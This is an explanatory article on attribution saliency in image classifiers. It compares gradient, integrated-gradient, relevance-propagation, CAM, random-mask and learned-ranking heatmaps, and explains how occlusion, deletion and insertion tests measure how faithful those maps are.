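# Attribution saliency and functional importance in vision models

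## What saliency and functional importance mean in a vision model

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image in which warm colours mark the parts that matter most for some purpose. In machine learning, that purpose is usually to explain a neural network's output. For example, when a network labels a photograph "dog", a separate procedure colours the pixels it scores as having contributed to the label. Engineers and doctors use these maps to check what evidence a network relies on, such as whether a network for chest X-rays responds to the lungs or to a marker the radiographer left on the film. A map can look convincing and still be wrong about what the network relies on. Checking it requires changing the image and seeing whether the output changes.

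If a heatmap for a photograph of a pomeranian highlights the dog's face, covering the face can test whether the network's answer depends on it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran this kind of test on an early image classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a tennis ball and recorded the network's output at every position. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the face, so the label depended on the face in this photograph. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

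In the same experiment, Zeiler and Fergus also checked which of the network's internal pattern detectors responded most strongly to each picture. For two other photographs, this detector picked out something different from what the classification depended on most. In a picture of a car, the strongest detector picked out the text on the bodywork, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest detector picked out people's faces, while the correct label depended on the dog. The network combines many detectors, so the one that responds most strongly need not determine the label.

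### Two meanings of "saliency"

Some of the confusion about heatmaps comes from the word "saliency". In the study of human and animal vision, it means the quality that makes some things "stand out from their neighbors and immediately grab our attention" (Itti, 2007, *Visual Salience*). *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a program that uses this idea to predict where attention will go first. The program compares each small spot of an image with its wider surroundings, at several scales, and produces 42 maps of local contrast: six for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for the orientation of edges. It then boosts the maps that have a few strong peaks, damps those with many similar peaks, and adds them all up into a single saliency map. The highest point on that map is the predicted first target of attention, which in one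 of the paper's photographs was an orange telephone box. The procedure uses no labels and no classifier. Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017) describe such saliency maps as efficient predictors of eye movements, and "visual saliency" is a good name for what they measure.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used "saliency map" in a different sense. They ranked an image's pixels by their influence on a trained classifier's score for a given class. The result is an attribution map, which scores each pixel or patch for its contribution to one particular output. Many later methods compute attribution maps with other formulas, and most of the literature still calls them saliency maps.

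Researchers still compare the two kinds of map as if one could validate the other. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) computed attribution maps for three families of networks on bird photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of facial expressions, then scored the maps against eye-tracking records, which they treated as ground truth. They kept the gaze data out of training, so the comparison is a fair measure of how closely the maps resemble human viewing. It is a much weaker test of whether the maps show the evidence the model used, because a map that differs from human gaze may be wrong, or it may correctly show evidence that people do not look at.

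The latter does seem to happen. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for explaining models that answer questions about images, produced maps that diverged from human attention in some cases where the model answered correctly. In one example, people looked at the players on a sports court, while the map marked the court's surface and lines, which are just as good a clue. But the overlap can be large. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) scored maps of where people attended as though they were explanations of the networks. These maps were mostly more faithful than the attribution maps, even though the participants knew nothing about how the networks worked. One likely reason is that the object that determines the label also tends to attract people's attention. Visual saliency can therefore be a decent guess at what a network uses, but it is still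 a guess because the data come from people.

### From pixels to an output

What a region can affect depends on how the network processes the image. A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, passes small learned filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. (Itti and colleagues used the same term for their contrast maps, which they computed with fixed formulas.) In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer turns a crop of 224 by 224 pixels into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Further layers combine these into maps for more complex patterns, and the top convolutional layer has 256 maps of 6 by 6. The early maps respond to edges and colours, and the later ones respond to things like dog faces and keyboards.

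A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. In the standard version, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the network flattens each patch, converts it into a vector with a learned linear map, and adds information about the patch's position. These vectors are called patch tokens. ViT-B/16, a common model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, has 196 of them per image (*LeVLJEPA*, 2026). In every layer, the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. By the last layer, the token at the position of the dog's ear also holds information from elsewhere in the image, so removing that last-layer token is a different intervention from covering the ear.

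Both designs then condense the grid into an embedding, one vector for the whole image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the original vision transformer paper, did this with an extra "class token" that passes through the layers with the patches and represents the image. Averaging the patch tokens worked about as well with an adjusted learning rate. Current practice varies. The classifier in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) takes the class token and the average of the patch tokens side by side as input. For SigLIP 2, which has no class token, the output of a separate attention-pooling layer replaces it.

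From the embedding $v$ a classifier computes a class score for each class $c$, typically a weighted sum $z_c = w_c \cdot v + b_c$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

To compare two images, one skips the classes and compares the embeddings $v$ and $v'$ directly. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

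$$s(v, v') = \frac{v \cdot v'}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert v' \rVert}$$

### Importance as an effect on a chosen output

Functional importance is how much a chosen output changes when someone removes or alters the information in a region or feature. If $g$ is the output, $x$ the image and $x_{-R}$ the same image with region $R$ replaced by something uninformative, the importance of the region is

$$I_R = g(x) - g(x_{-R})$$

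Stefani and colleagues give this formula for the case where $g$ is a class score. A positive value means that the region was raising the output, and a negative value means that it was lowering it. Both terms come from actual runs of the network, so this is an intervention rather than an estimate. The replacement (grey, black or blur) is part of the intervention and can change the result.

Importance also depends on the choice of $g$, which people forget more easily. The dog's face can be important only to a particular quantity the network computes, and a region can matter to a class score without mattering to the class probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred to work with scores because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. In an extreme case, covering a strip of background might lower every class score by 2. The strip would then matter to the "pomeranian"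 score but not to the "pomeranian" probability, because the common factor cancels in the softmax formula and every probability stays the same.

An explanation can also contrast two classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may separate the two breeds but not help explain why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. The output to measure for the contrastive question is the difference between the two class probabilities.

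When a model's output is the similarity of two images, a region's importance also depends on the other image. The tennis ball may contribute little to the photograph's similarity to another picture of a pomeranian, but a lot to its similarity to a picture of a tennis court. Attribution research turned to similarity late. *Why do These Match?* (2019) states that the saliency methods it adapted were all designed to explain categorical predictions.

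A less familiar output is the agreement between a model's similarities and people's. In *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) used sets of 120 images for which people had judged the similarity of pairs. They computed similarities for the same pairs from a network's embeddings, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, and correlated them with the human judgments. Then they switched off one of the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer and recalculated the correlation. The drop in correlation is that feature map's importance for the agreement. A negative drop means the network matches people better without the feature map. The feature map may still help with classification, because $g$ here depends on the human judges as well as the network.

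### Four properties of a region

People conflate four things when they call a region "important". Each is a property of a different object and needs its own kind of evidence.

| Property of the region | What it depends on | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching | The image and its viewers | Track people's eyes, or run a gaze model |
| Highly attributed | The attribution method, the network, the image and the output | Run the method |
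| Statistically informative | The data | Check whether the region's content varies with the label |
| Causally influential | The network, the image and the output | Alter the region and run the network again |

An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separates saliency from functional importance. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs after stamping a translucent watermark on half of the images of each class. The watermark is bright and sharp-edged, so it is easy to notice, but it carries no information about the label. Under all five attribution methods in the study, the watermarked area typically received about twice the attribution of the average pixel. Yet the watermark had little effect on performance. The chance that a network ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat was 88.6% on test images with the same mix of watermarks and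 89.2% on images with none. These figures are averages over many images, so individual scores may have changed more than they suggest.

Clark and colleagues also trained networks on images where the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and only 20% of the cats, which made it informative. The same measure fell from 92.3% to 79.0% when the test images no longer had this correlation, which shows that the networks used the watermark. The attribution maps looked much the same as before.

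A region can also influence a network's output without being informative about the answer. If the uninformative watermark lay across a dog's ear, a good network could use the watermark's visible pattern to subtract its brightness from the fur underneath. The watermark would then be a suppressor, the statistical term for a feature that carries no information about the answer by itself but helps to cancel noise in features that do. Altering it would change the output. Conversely, a region can be informative in the data even though a particular network has never learned to use it.

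### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map is supposed to track the last row of the table. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it agrees with functional importance in the model it explains, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the standard statement of this distinction, comes from language research and defines faithfulness more broadly, as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process. Interventions on the image capture only part of that, but researchers can carry them out.

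The plausibility of a saliency map for an image is often judged by where the highlighted pixels fall. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes scores that count how many of them fall inside a hand-drawn outline of the object, and warns that a map that scores well may misrepresent the features the model uses. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows two maps for a photograph of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks sensible, but it looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so someone who saw only the husky map would be reassured without good reason.

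Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Labels from human annotators are also unsuitable, because they record what the model should have used, and an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. For example, the network classifies the pomeranian with its face covered as "tennis ball". A map centred on the visible part of the dog would match an annotator's outline of the animal but quite possibly miss the evidence the network used.

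Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. In their worst case, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

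They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail on some input, so it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Even that question may be too general. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, measured the faithfulness of heatmaps for four families of networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They first removed regions by setting the pixels to zero. When they repeated the test with blur, the ranking of the families reversed. They concluded that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of model, attribution method and way of altering the image, and that anyone reporting a score should specify all three.

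## How attribution methods compute a heatmap

Every attribution method starts with a trained network, an image and a chosen output, such as the score for "pomeranian". Some methods estimate local sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Others divide the output among the pixels. Masking methods hide parts of the image and record the output. These methods compute different quantities, so two heatmaps of the same network can disagree even if both are computed correctly.

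A small function makes the differences concrete:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how clearly a dog's left and right ears are visible, and that $f$ is the output of an ear detector, which stops rising once $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 1. At (1, 1) both ears are fully visible, and either alone would bring $f$ to its maximum. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje use a network with this behaviour in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) to show where several attribution methods fail.

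### Gradients

The simplest map is the plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to image classifiers. They began with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much it matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients. If $g$ is the output and $x_{p,r}$ is the value of pixel $p$ in colour channel $r$, the map is

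$$M_p = \max_r \left| \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_{p,r}} \right|$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels. A large gradient means that a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot. The gradient does not measure how much the output would change if the pixel were removed.

When the output has levelled off, the gradient can be zero even for features the output depends on, a problem called saturation. At (1, 1), reducing $x_1$ to 0.99 lowers the sum to 1.99 but leaves $f$ at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, although the ears are the only evidence the detector has. In a real network, saturation can affect some internal units and not others, so a gradient map may omit one piece of evidence and show another.

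Taking the absolute value also distorts the heatmap, because it discards the sign. A pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it.

A common variant keeps the gradient's sign and multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the pixel were set to zero, assuming the network is linear over that range. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, this makes an all-zero image the implicit baseline. If zero represents black, a dog's black nose gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. Multiplying by the pixel's value also doesn't fix saturation, because the product is still zero wherever the gradient is zero.

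### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around saturation by also computing gradients where the output is still changing. They start from a baseline image $x'$ that contains no evidence, usually a black one, and fade it gradually into the real image $x$. The attribution of pixel $i$ is its total change in value times its average gradient along the way:

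$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

For the ear detector with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(t, t)$, where $f = \min(2t, 1)$. Both gradients are 1 until $t = 0.5$ and 0 after that. Each gradient integrates to 0.5, and since each input changes by 1, each attribution is also 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, which is exactly $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$. The same holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere:

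$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = g(x) - g(x')$$

Because of this property, called completeness, each value is a share of the change in output between the baseline and the image. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and each step takes one gradient computation.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from their baseline to their actual values, and assigns half the output to each. Both rules satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is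 "somewhat subjective".

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives zero attribution to any pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the image, so a black nose again gets none when the baseline is black.

### Paths made by generative models

Some researchers suspect that gradients are unreliable on half-darkened photographs, which look unlike anything in a network's training data. Several recent methods therefore replace the fade from black with a curved path made by a generative model, which turns random noise into the photograph in small steps. These methods change both the baseline and the path, which makes it hard to tell why their maps improve. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) separated the effects of the two changes in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*

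In theory, the choice of path should have little effect. For a given baseline and image, completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, so a different path can only move credit from one pixel to another, and only if the network's response to one pixel depends on the others.

The experiment used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled images), 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers. Kavak and Wachinger explained two classifiers on each set, one convolutional network and one transformer. They used two generative models, a flow-matching model with fairly straight paths and a diffusion model with more curved ones. For each, they compared four ways of getting from a baseline to the photograph:

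- the full path of the generative model, starting from the noise that it links to this photograph
- a straight line from the same noise
- a straight line from the noise that belongs to a different photograph
- a straight line from fresh random noise, which needs no generative model

The maps were scored on nine measures covering faithfulness, overlap with the object and sensitivity to the chosen class. The flower photographs had no object outlines, so overlap could not be measured on them, which left 48 statistical tests for each comparison.

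| Comparison | Flow-matching model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against full path | 10 better, 13 worse, 25 unclear | 33 better, 3 worse, 12 unclear |
| Another photograph's noise against the photograph's own | 16 better, 4 worse, 28 unclear | 17 better, 3 worse, 28 unclear |
| Fresh noise against full path | 23 better, 5 worse, 20 unclear | 40 better, 0 worse, 8 unclear |

Straightening the path helped a lot with the diffusion model but made no consistent difference with the flow-matching model, where the full path did better slightly more often than it did worse. A straight line from fresh noise did better than the full path of both models, so most of the benefit seems to come from replacing the black baseline.

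The best method overall averaged straight-line attributions over 16 random-noise baselines. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures, but it also used 16 times as many gradient computations as a single path, which gave it an advantage over most of the other methods. To control for this, Kavak and Wachinger compared it with an average over 16 different paths from one noise baseline, which takes the same amount of computation. Averaging over baselines was better in 40 of the 48 tests and worse in one. They did not test methods whose paths run through the compressed internal space of an autoencoder, where generative models may still help.

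### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides the output into shares, but it works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way to decompose a classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. In a linear model, the natural contribution of input $i$ is its value times its weight, $x_i w_i$. The method applies the same idea to every unit in the network. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$:

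$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The process starts from the class score at the output and works back to the pixels. The relevances in each layer are meant to add up to that score. Positive relevance counts for the class and negative relevance against it.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become huge. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the usual remedies, an "epsilon rule" that adds a small constant to the denominator and a "gamma rule" that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, which tends to produce more faithful maps than any single rule but makes the map depend on which rules they choose.

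The result can also depend on how the network is wired, as the ear detector shows. For nonnegative inputs, $f$ equals $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. A network built this way has two hidden units. At (1, 1), their values are 2 and 1, and they receive relevances of 2 and −1. The first unit passes 1 to each input and the second passes −0.5, so each input gets 0.5. But $f$ also equals $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. In a network built that way, the only hidden unit is off at (1, 1), so it passes nothing back and both inputs get 0.

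This calculation ignores the constants inside the units. If the constants also receive a share, both inputs get 0 in the first network as well. Multiplying gradient by input gives the same result, and Shrikumar and colleagues note that the basic rule is equivalent to that product up to a scaling factor. Sundararajan and colleagues consider dependence on the wiring a serious flaw, because two networks that always give the same answers should have the same explanation. It may matter less to someone studying the internal computation.

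### Grad-CAM and Score-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, builds a heatmap from a network's feature maps instead of its pixels. The original version works only for networks that average each of their last feature maps and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $w_k$ is its weight for the class and $Z$ is the number of positions, then

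$$g = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The inner sum is the heatmap. Its average over all positions equals the class score, apart from any constant term, so each position contributes an exact share of the score.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other convolutional networks by using average gradients as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial g}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

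The weight $\alpha_k$ is a local sensitivity, and the activation shows where the feature map is active. Their product is generally neither an exact share of the score nor a measured effect. Each feature map also gets a single weight for the whole image, even if it matters only in some places. Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 image. Smooth interpolation hides the squares but adds no detail, so the edge of a warm patch is weak evidence of exactly which pixels matter.

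The weights can also mislead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, looked at three feature maps for one photograph and checked how much the class score rose when only the regions marked by each were visible. The one that marked the head had the largest Grad-CAM weight but produced the smallest rise. Their own method, Score-CAM, uses this check to set the weights. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by the resulting mask $H_k$. The network then scores the masked image:

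$$s_k = g(x \odot H_k) - g(x'), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $x'$ is again a baseline image. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, as in Grad-CAM. Each weight now reflects a real effect of masking, which requires running the network once per feature map. The value at a single position still comes from adding up coarse activations, so it does not reflect such an effect. The exponential also makes every weight positive, so a feature map that lowers the score still adds a little to the heatmap.

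### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, need only the network's inputs and outputs. They generate random grids of 7 by 7 cells, in which each cell is on or off with equal probability. They enlarge each grid smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and use it to darken parts of the image. After running the network on 4,000 or 8,000 masked copies, they calculate a score for every pixel $p$:

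$$S(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, g(x \odot M) \mid M(p) = 1 \,\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\, \mathbb{E}[M(p)]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(p)$$

One method scores each pixel by averaging the network's output over randomly masked copies of the image in which that pixel is visible. In one example, a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, which the network had apparently mistaken for a cow.

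Even unimportant pixels get scores above zero. Suppose that random masks hide each of the two ears independently half of the time. The ear detector outputs 1 whenever either ear is visible, so each ear scores 1. A patch of background with no influence on the detector scores 0.75, because at least one ear is visible in three cases out of four. Only the differences between scores are informative, and a heatmap that stretches them over the full range of colours makes small differences look large. The maps are also coarse, since each grid cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues show cases where random sampling leaves noise in the background.

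### Networks trained to rank pixels

A common test of a map removes or restores pixels in the order the map ranks them and tracks the output. Some recent methods train a second network to do well on this test. For a map $a$ of an image with $d$ pixels, the quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} g\big(x_{\text{top-}k(a)}\big)$$

where $x_{\text{top-}k(a)}$ is the image with only its $k$ highest-ranked pixels visible. A good ranking restores the output early and therefore has a high average. The difficulty is that sorting happens in jumps, and training needs smooth changes. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, add random noise to the scores, select the top $k$ and use a smooth approximation of the selection to compute gradients. The network under study stays fixed, and the second network learns from its internal activations which pixels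 to rank first.

The method was tested on four classifiers with 1,000 images. The score was the area under the restoring curve minus the area under the removing curve, so higher is better. The method averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It took about 4 milliseconds, while RISE took nearly 13 seconds. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, RISE ranked first and the method ranked fifth.

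*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft version of sorting in which a region can partly occupy several ranks. During training, the method ranks the cells of a grid whose size and position keep changing, to stop the second network from exploiting individual pixels. The finished maps have a value for every pixel and follow the outlines of objects closely. These outlines could come partly from what DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision model, has learned about objects, because the second network receives the image as processed by DINOv3, and the classifier isn't used to produce the map unless the user adds an optional refinement step.

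Both methods predict a ranking from what they learned on other images, so they can be wrong about the image at hand. Møller and colleagues report that their method sometimes focuses on the wrong area. Good scores are also less surprising when the training goal and the test are nearly the same. The values only rank pixels, so a pixel with a value of 0.8 ranks above one with 0.4 but need not have twice the effect.

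*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a ranking of regions separately for each image, which requires no training. At each step, the standard search tests every remaining region and adds the one that improves the result most, so doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the computation. PhaseWin discards weak candidates early and compares only a few promising ones at a time, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of regions. Its rankings are almost as faithful as those of the full search.

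### Maps that ignore the class

A map for "dog" should usually differ from a map for "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues found that, in a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM marked the right animal for each label. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, produced nearly identical maps for the two labels.

Kavak and Wachinger measured how much a heatmap depends on the class by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class, on a scale where 1 means the two are the same. Guided backpropagation scored 0.98. The plain gradient scored 0.56 with absolute values and 0.48 with signs, so discarding the sign makes a map less specific to its class. The average over 16 noise baselines scored lowest, at 0.40. The highest point of a guided backpropagation map fell on the object in 84% of cases,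 so these maps can be plausible even though they barely depend on the class.

### Why correct maps disagree

The methods give the following results for the ear detector at (1, 1):

| Method | What it estimates | Left ear | Right ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Local sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Share of the output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation | Share of the output | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 |
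| Grad-CAM, with the ears as two cells of one feature map | Sensitivity times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Hiding one ear | Effect of masking | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | Average output with the ear visible | 1 | 1 |
| Trained ranking | Order of importance | Tied | Tied |

The gradient is zero because small changes have no effect on the output. Hiding one ear also has no effect, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Hiding both lowers it to 0, and integrated gradients divides that drop equally between the ears.

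In a linear model with no constant term and an all-zero baseline, most differences between attribution methods would disappear. Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and hiding one input would all give $w_i x_i$, and RISE would rank the inputs in the same order. The plain gradient would still differ because it gives only the weight $w_i$. Deep networks are far from linear, and they often have several pieces of evidence for the same answer, such as an animal's two ears. Disagreement between two maps is therefore normal and does not show that either is wrong.

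## How removing image regions measures their importance

Two correctly computed attribution maps can disagree, so a way to check maps against the network itself is needed. Researchers usually remove parts of the image and record how the output changes. The result depends on which parts they remove together and what they replace those parts with.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one region at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. This produces a heatmap in which each value is the measured effect $I_R$ of covering one region.

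Occlusion needs a separate run of the network for each region, so a grid of 14 by 14 cells takes 196 runs. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, used such a grid to explain networks that assign a class to every pixel of a photograph. To compare the occlusion maps with two kinds of gradient-based map, they covered the 20% of an object's pixels that each map ranked highest. The network's confidence fell further with the occlusion maps. This test favours occlusion somewhat, because occlusion maps are also made by covering pixels. The occlusion maps were slower to compute and less stable under small changes to the photograph, and a fixed grid can miss thin structures.

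### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves test a map that any method has produced:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest. If the map has a separate value for each colour channel, combine them first, for example by taking the largest absolute value.
2. For the deletion curve, start with the full image and replace its pixels in that order, a few at a time. After each step, run the network and record the output, usually the probability of the class.
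3. For the insertion curve, start with a blank or blurred image and restore the original pixels in the same order, again recording the output.
4. Average the recorded outputs to get the area under each curve.

If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels out of $d$, $x_{-T_k}$ is the image without them and $x_{T_k}$ is the image with only them visible, the areas are

$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} g(x_{-T_k}), \qquad A_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} g(x_{T_k})$$

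A good map makes the output fall early under deletion and rise early under insertion, so it has a low deletion area and a high insertion area. Suppose a photograph is divided into four regions and the network gives the label "pomeranian" a probability of 0.9. If the map ranks the dog's face first, the probability might fall to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 as the regions are removed, which gives a deletion area of about 0.13. If the map ranks the face last, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05, which gives an area of about 0.64.

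An area can't be judged good or bad on its own, because it also depends on the network's initial confidence and on the replacement value. Removing regions from the same images in a random order provides a reference point.

Studies differ in what they replace pixels with, how many they remove, and in what order. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced the insertion curve, set deleted pixels to zero but start insertion from a blurred image. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred image for both curves, with a blur window about a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, stop after removing 15% of the pixels, because the image looks less like the network's training data as more are removed. They also run deletion in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, so that a high area under the curve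 is good. With the same replacement value, a full reverse deletion produces the same images as insertion, in the opposite order.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

Removing regions one at a time can miss their importance. For the ear detector $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at (1, 1), removing either ear alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it.

A region is necessary if removing it lowers the output. It is sufficient if the output stays high when only that region is visible. Both properties come in degrees, and researchers measure them with two quantities called comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

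$$C(R) = g(x) - g(x_{-R}), \qquad S(R) = g(x) - g(x_R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the same as the importance $I_R$, and a high value means that the region is necessary. The sufficiency score runs the other way: a low value means that the region is sufficient. The values for the ear detector, with a patch of background added, are:

| Region | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
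|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ear | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Both ears | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Background | 0 | 1 | No | No |

Occlusion with a small square measures the comprehensiveness of one region at a time, so if either ear alone is enough for the model's prediction, each ear gets the same score as the background. Shrikumar and colleagues raise this objection against perturbation methods in general. A square large enough to hide both ears would reveal their importance, but researchers rarely know in advance which regions can substitute for each other. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches and far more groups of three or more.

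Removing regions one at a time can also overstate their combined importance. If the detector required both ears, as in $\min(x_1, x_2)$, removing either one would lower the output by 1. The two effects would add up to 2, although removing both ears would lower the output by only 1.

A deletion curve removes regions cumulatively, so it can detect redundancy. Suppose the image consists of the two ears and two background patches. If a map ranks both ears first, the output after each removal is 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the deletion area is 0.25. If the map ranks one ear first and the other last, the output is 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the area is 0.75. The insertion area is 1 for both maps because the first ear is enough to bring the output to 1, so it does not reflect where the map ranks the second ear.

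Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a dog detector outputs 0.6 if at least one ear is visible and adds 0.4 if the nose is visible. One ear alone preserves more of the output than the nose alone (0.6 against 0.4), so it scores higher on sufficiency. Removing the nose lowers the output by 0.4, while removing one ear doesn't change it because the other is still visible, so the nose scores higher on comprehensiveness. Neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose. Someone who suspects that a hospital's marker can trigger a diagnosis by itself, for instance, needs to test sufficiency.

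Sakib and colleagues found a similar disagreement in practice. Occlusion did best on deletion, but a gradient-based method with broader maps did best on insertion.

### The replacement problem

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with other values, such as black. But a black patch is itself a visible pattern that may never have appeared in the training data. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing content or the patch.

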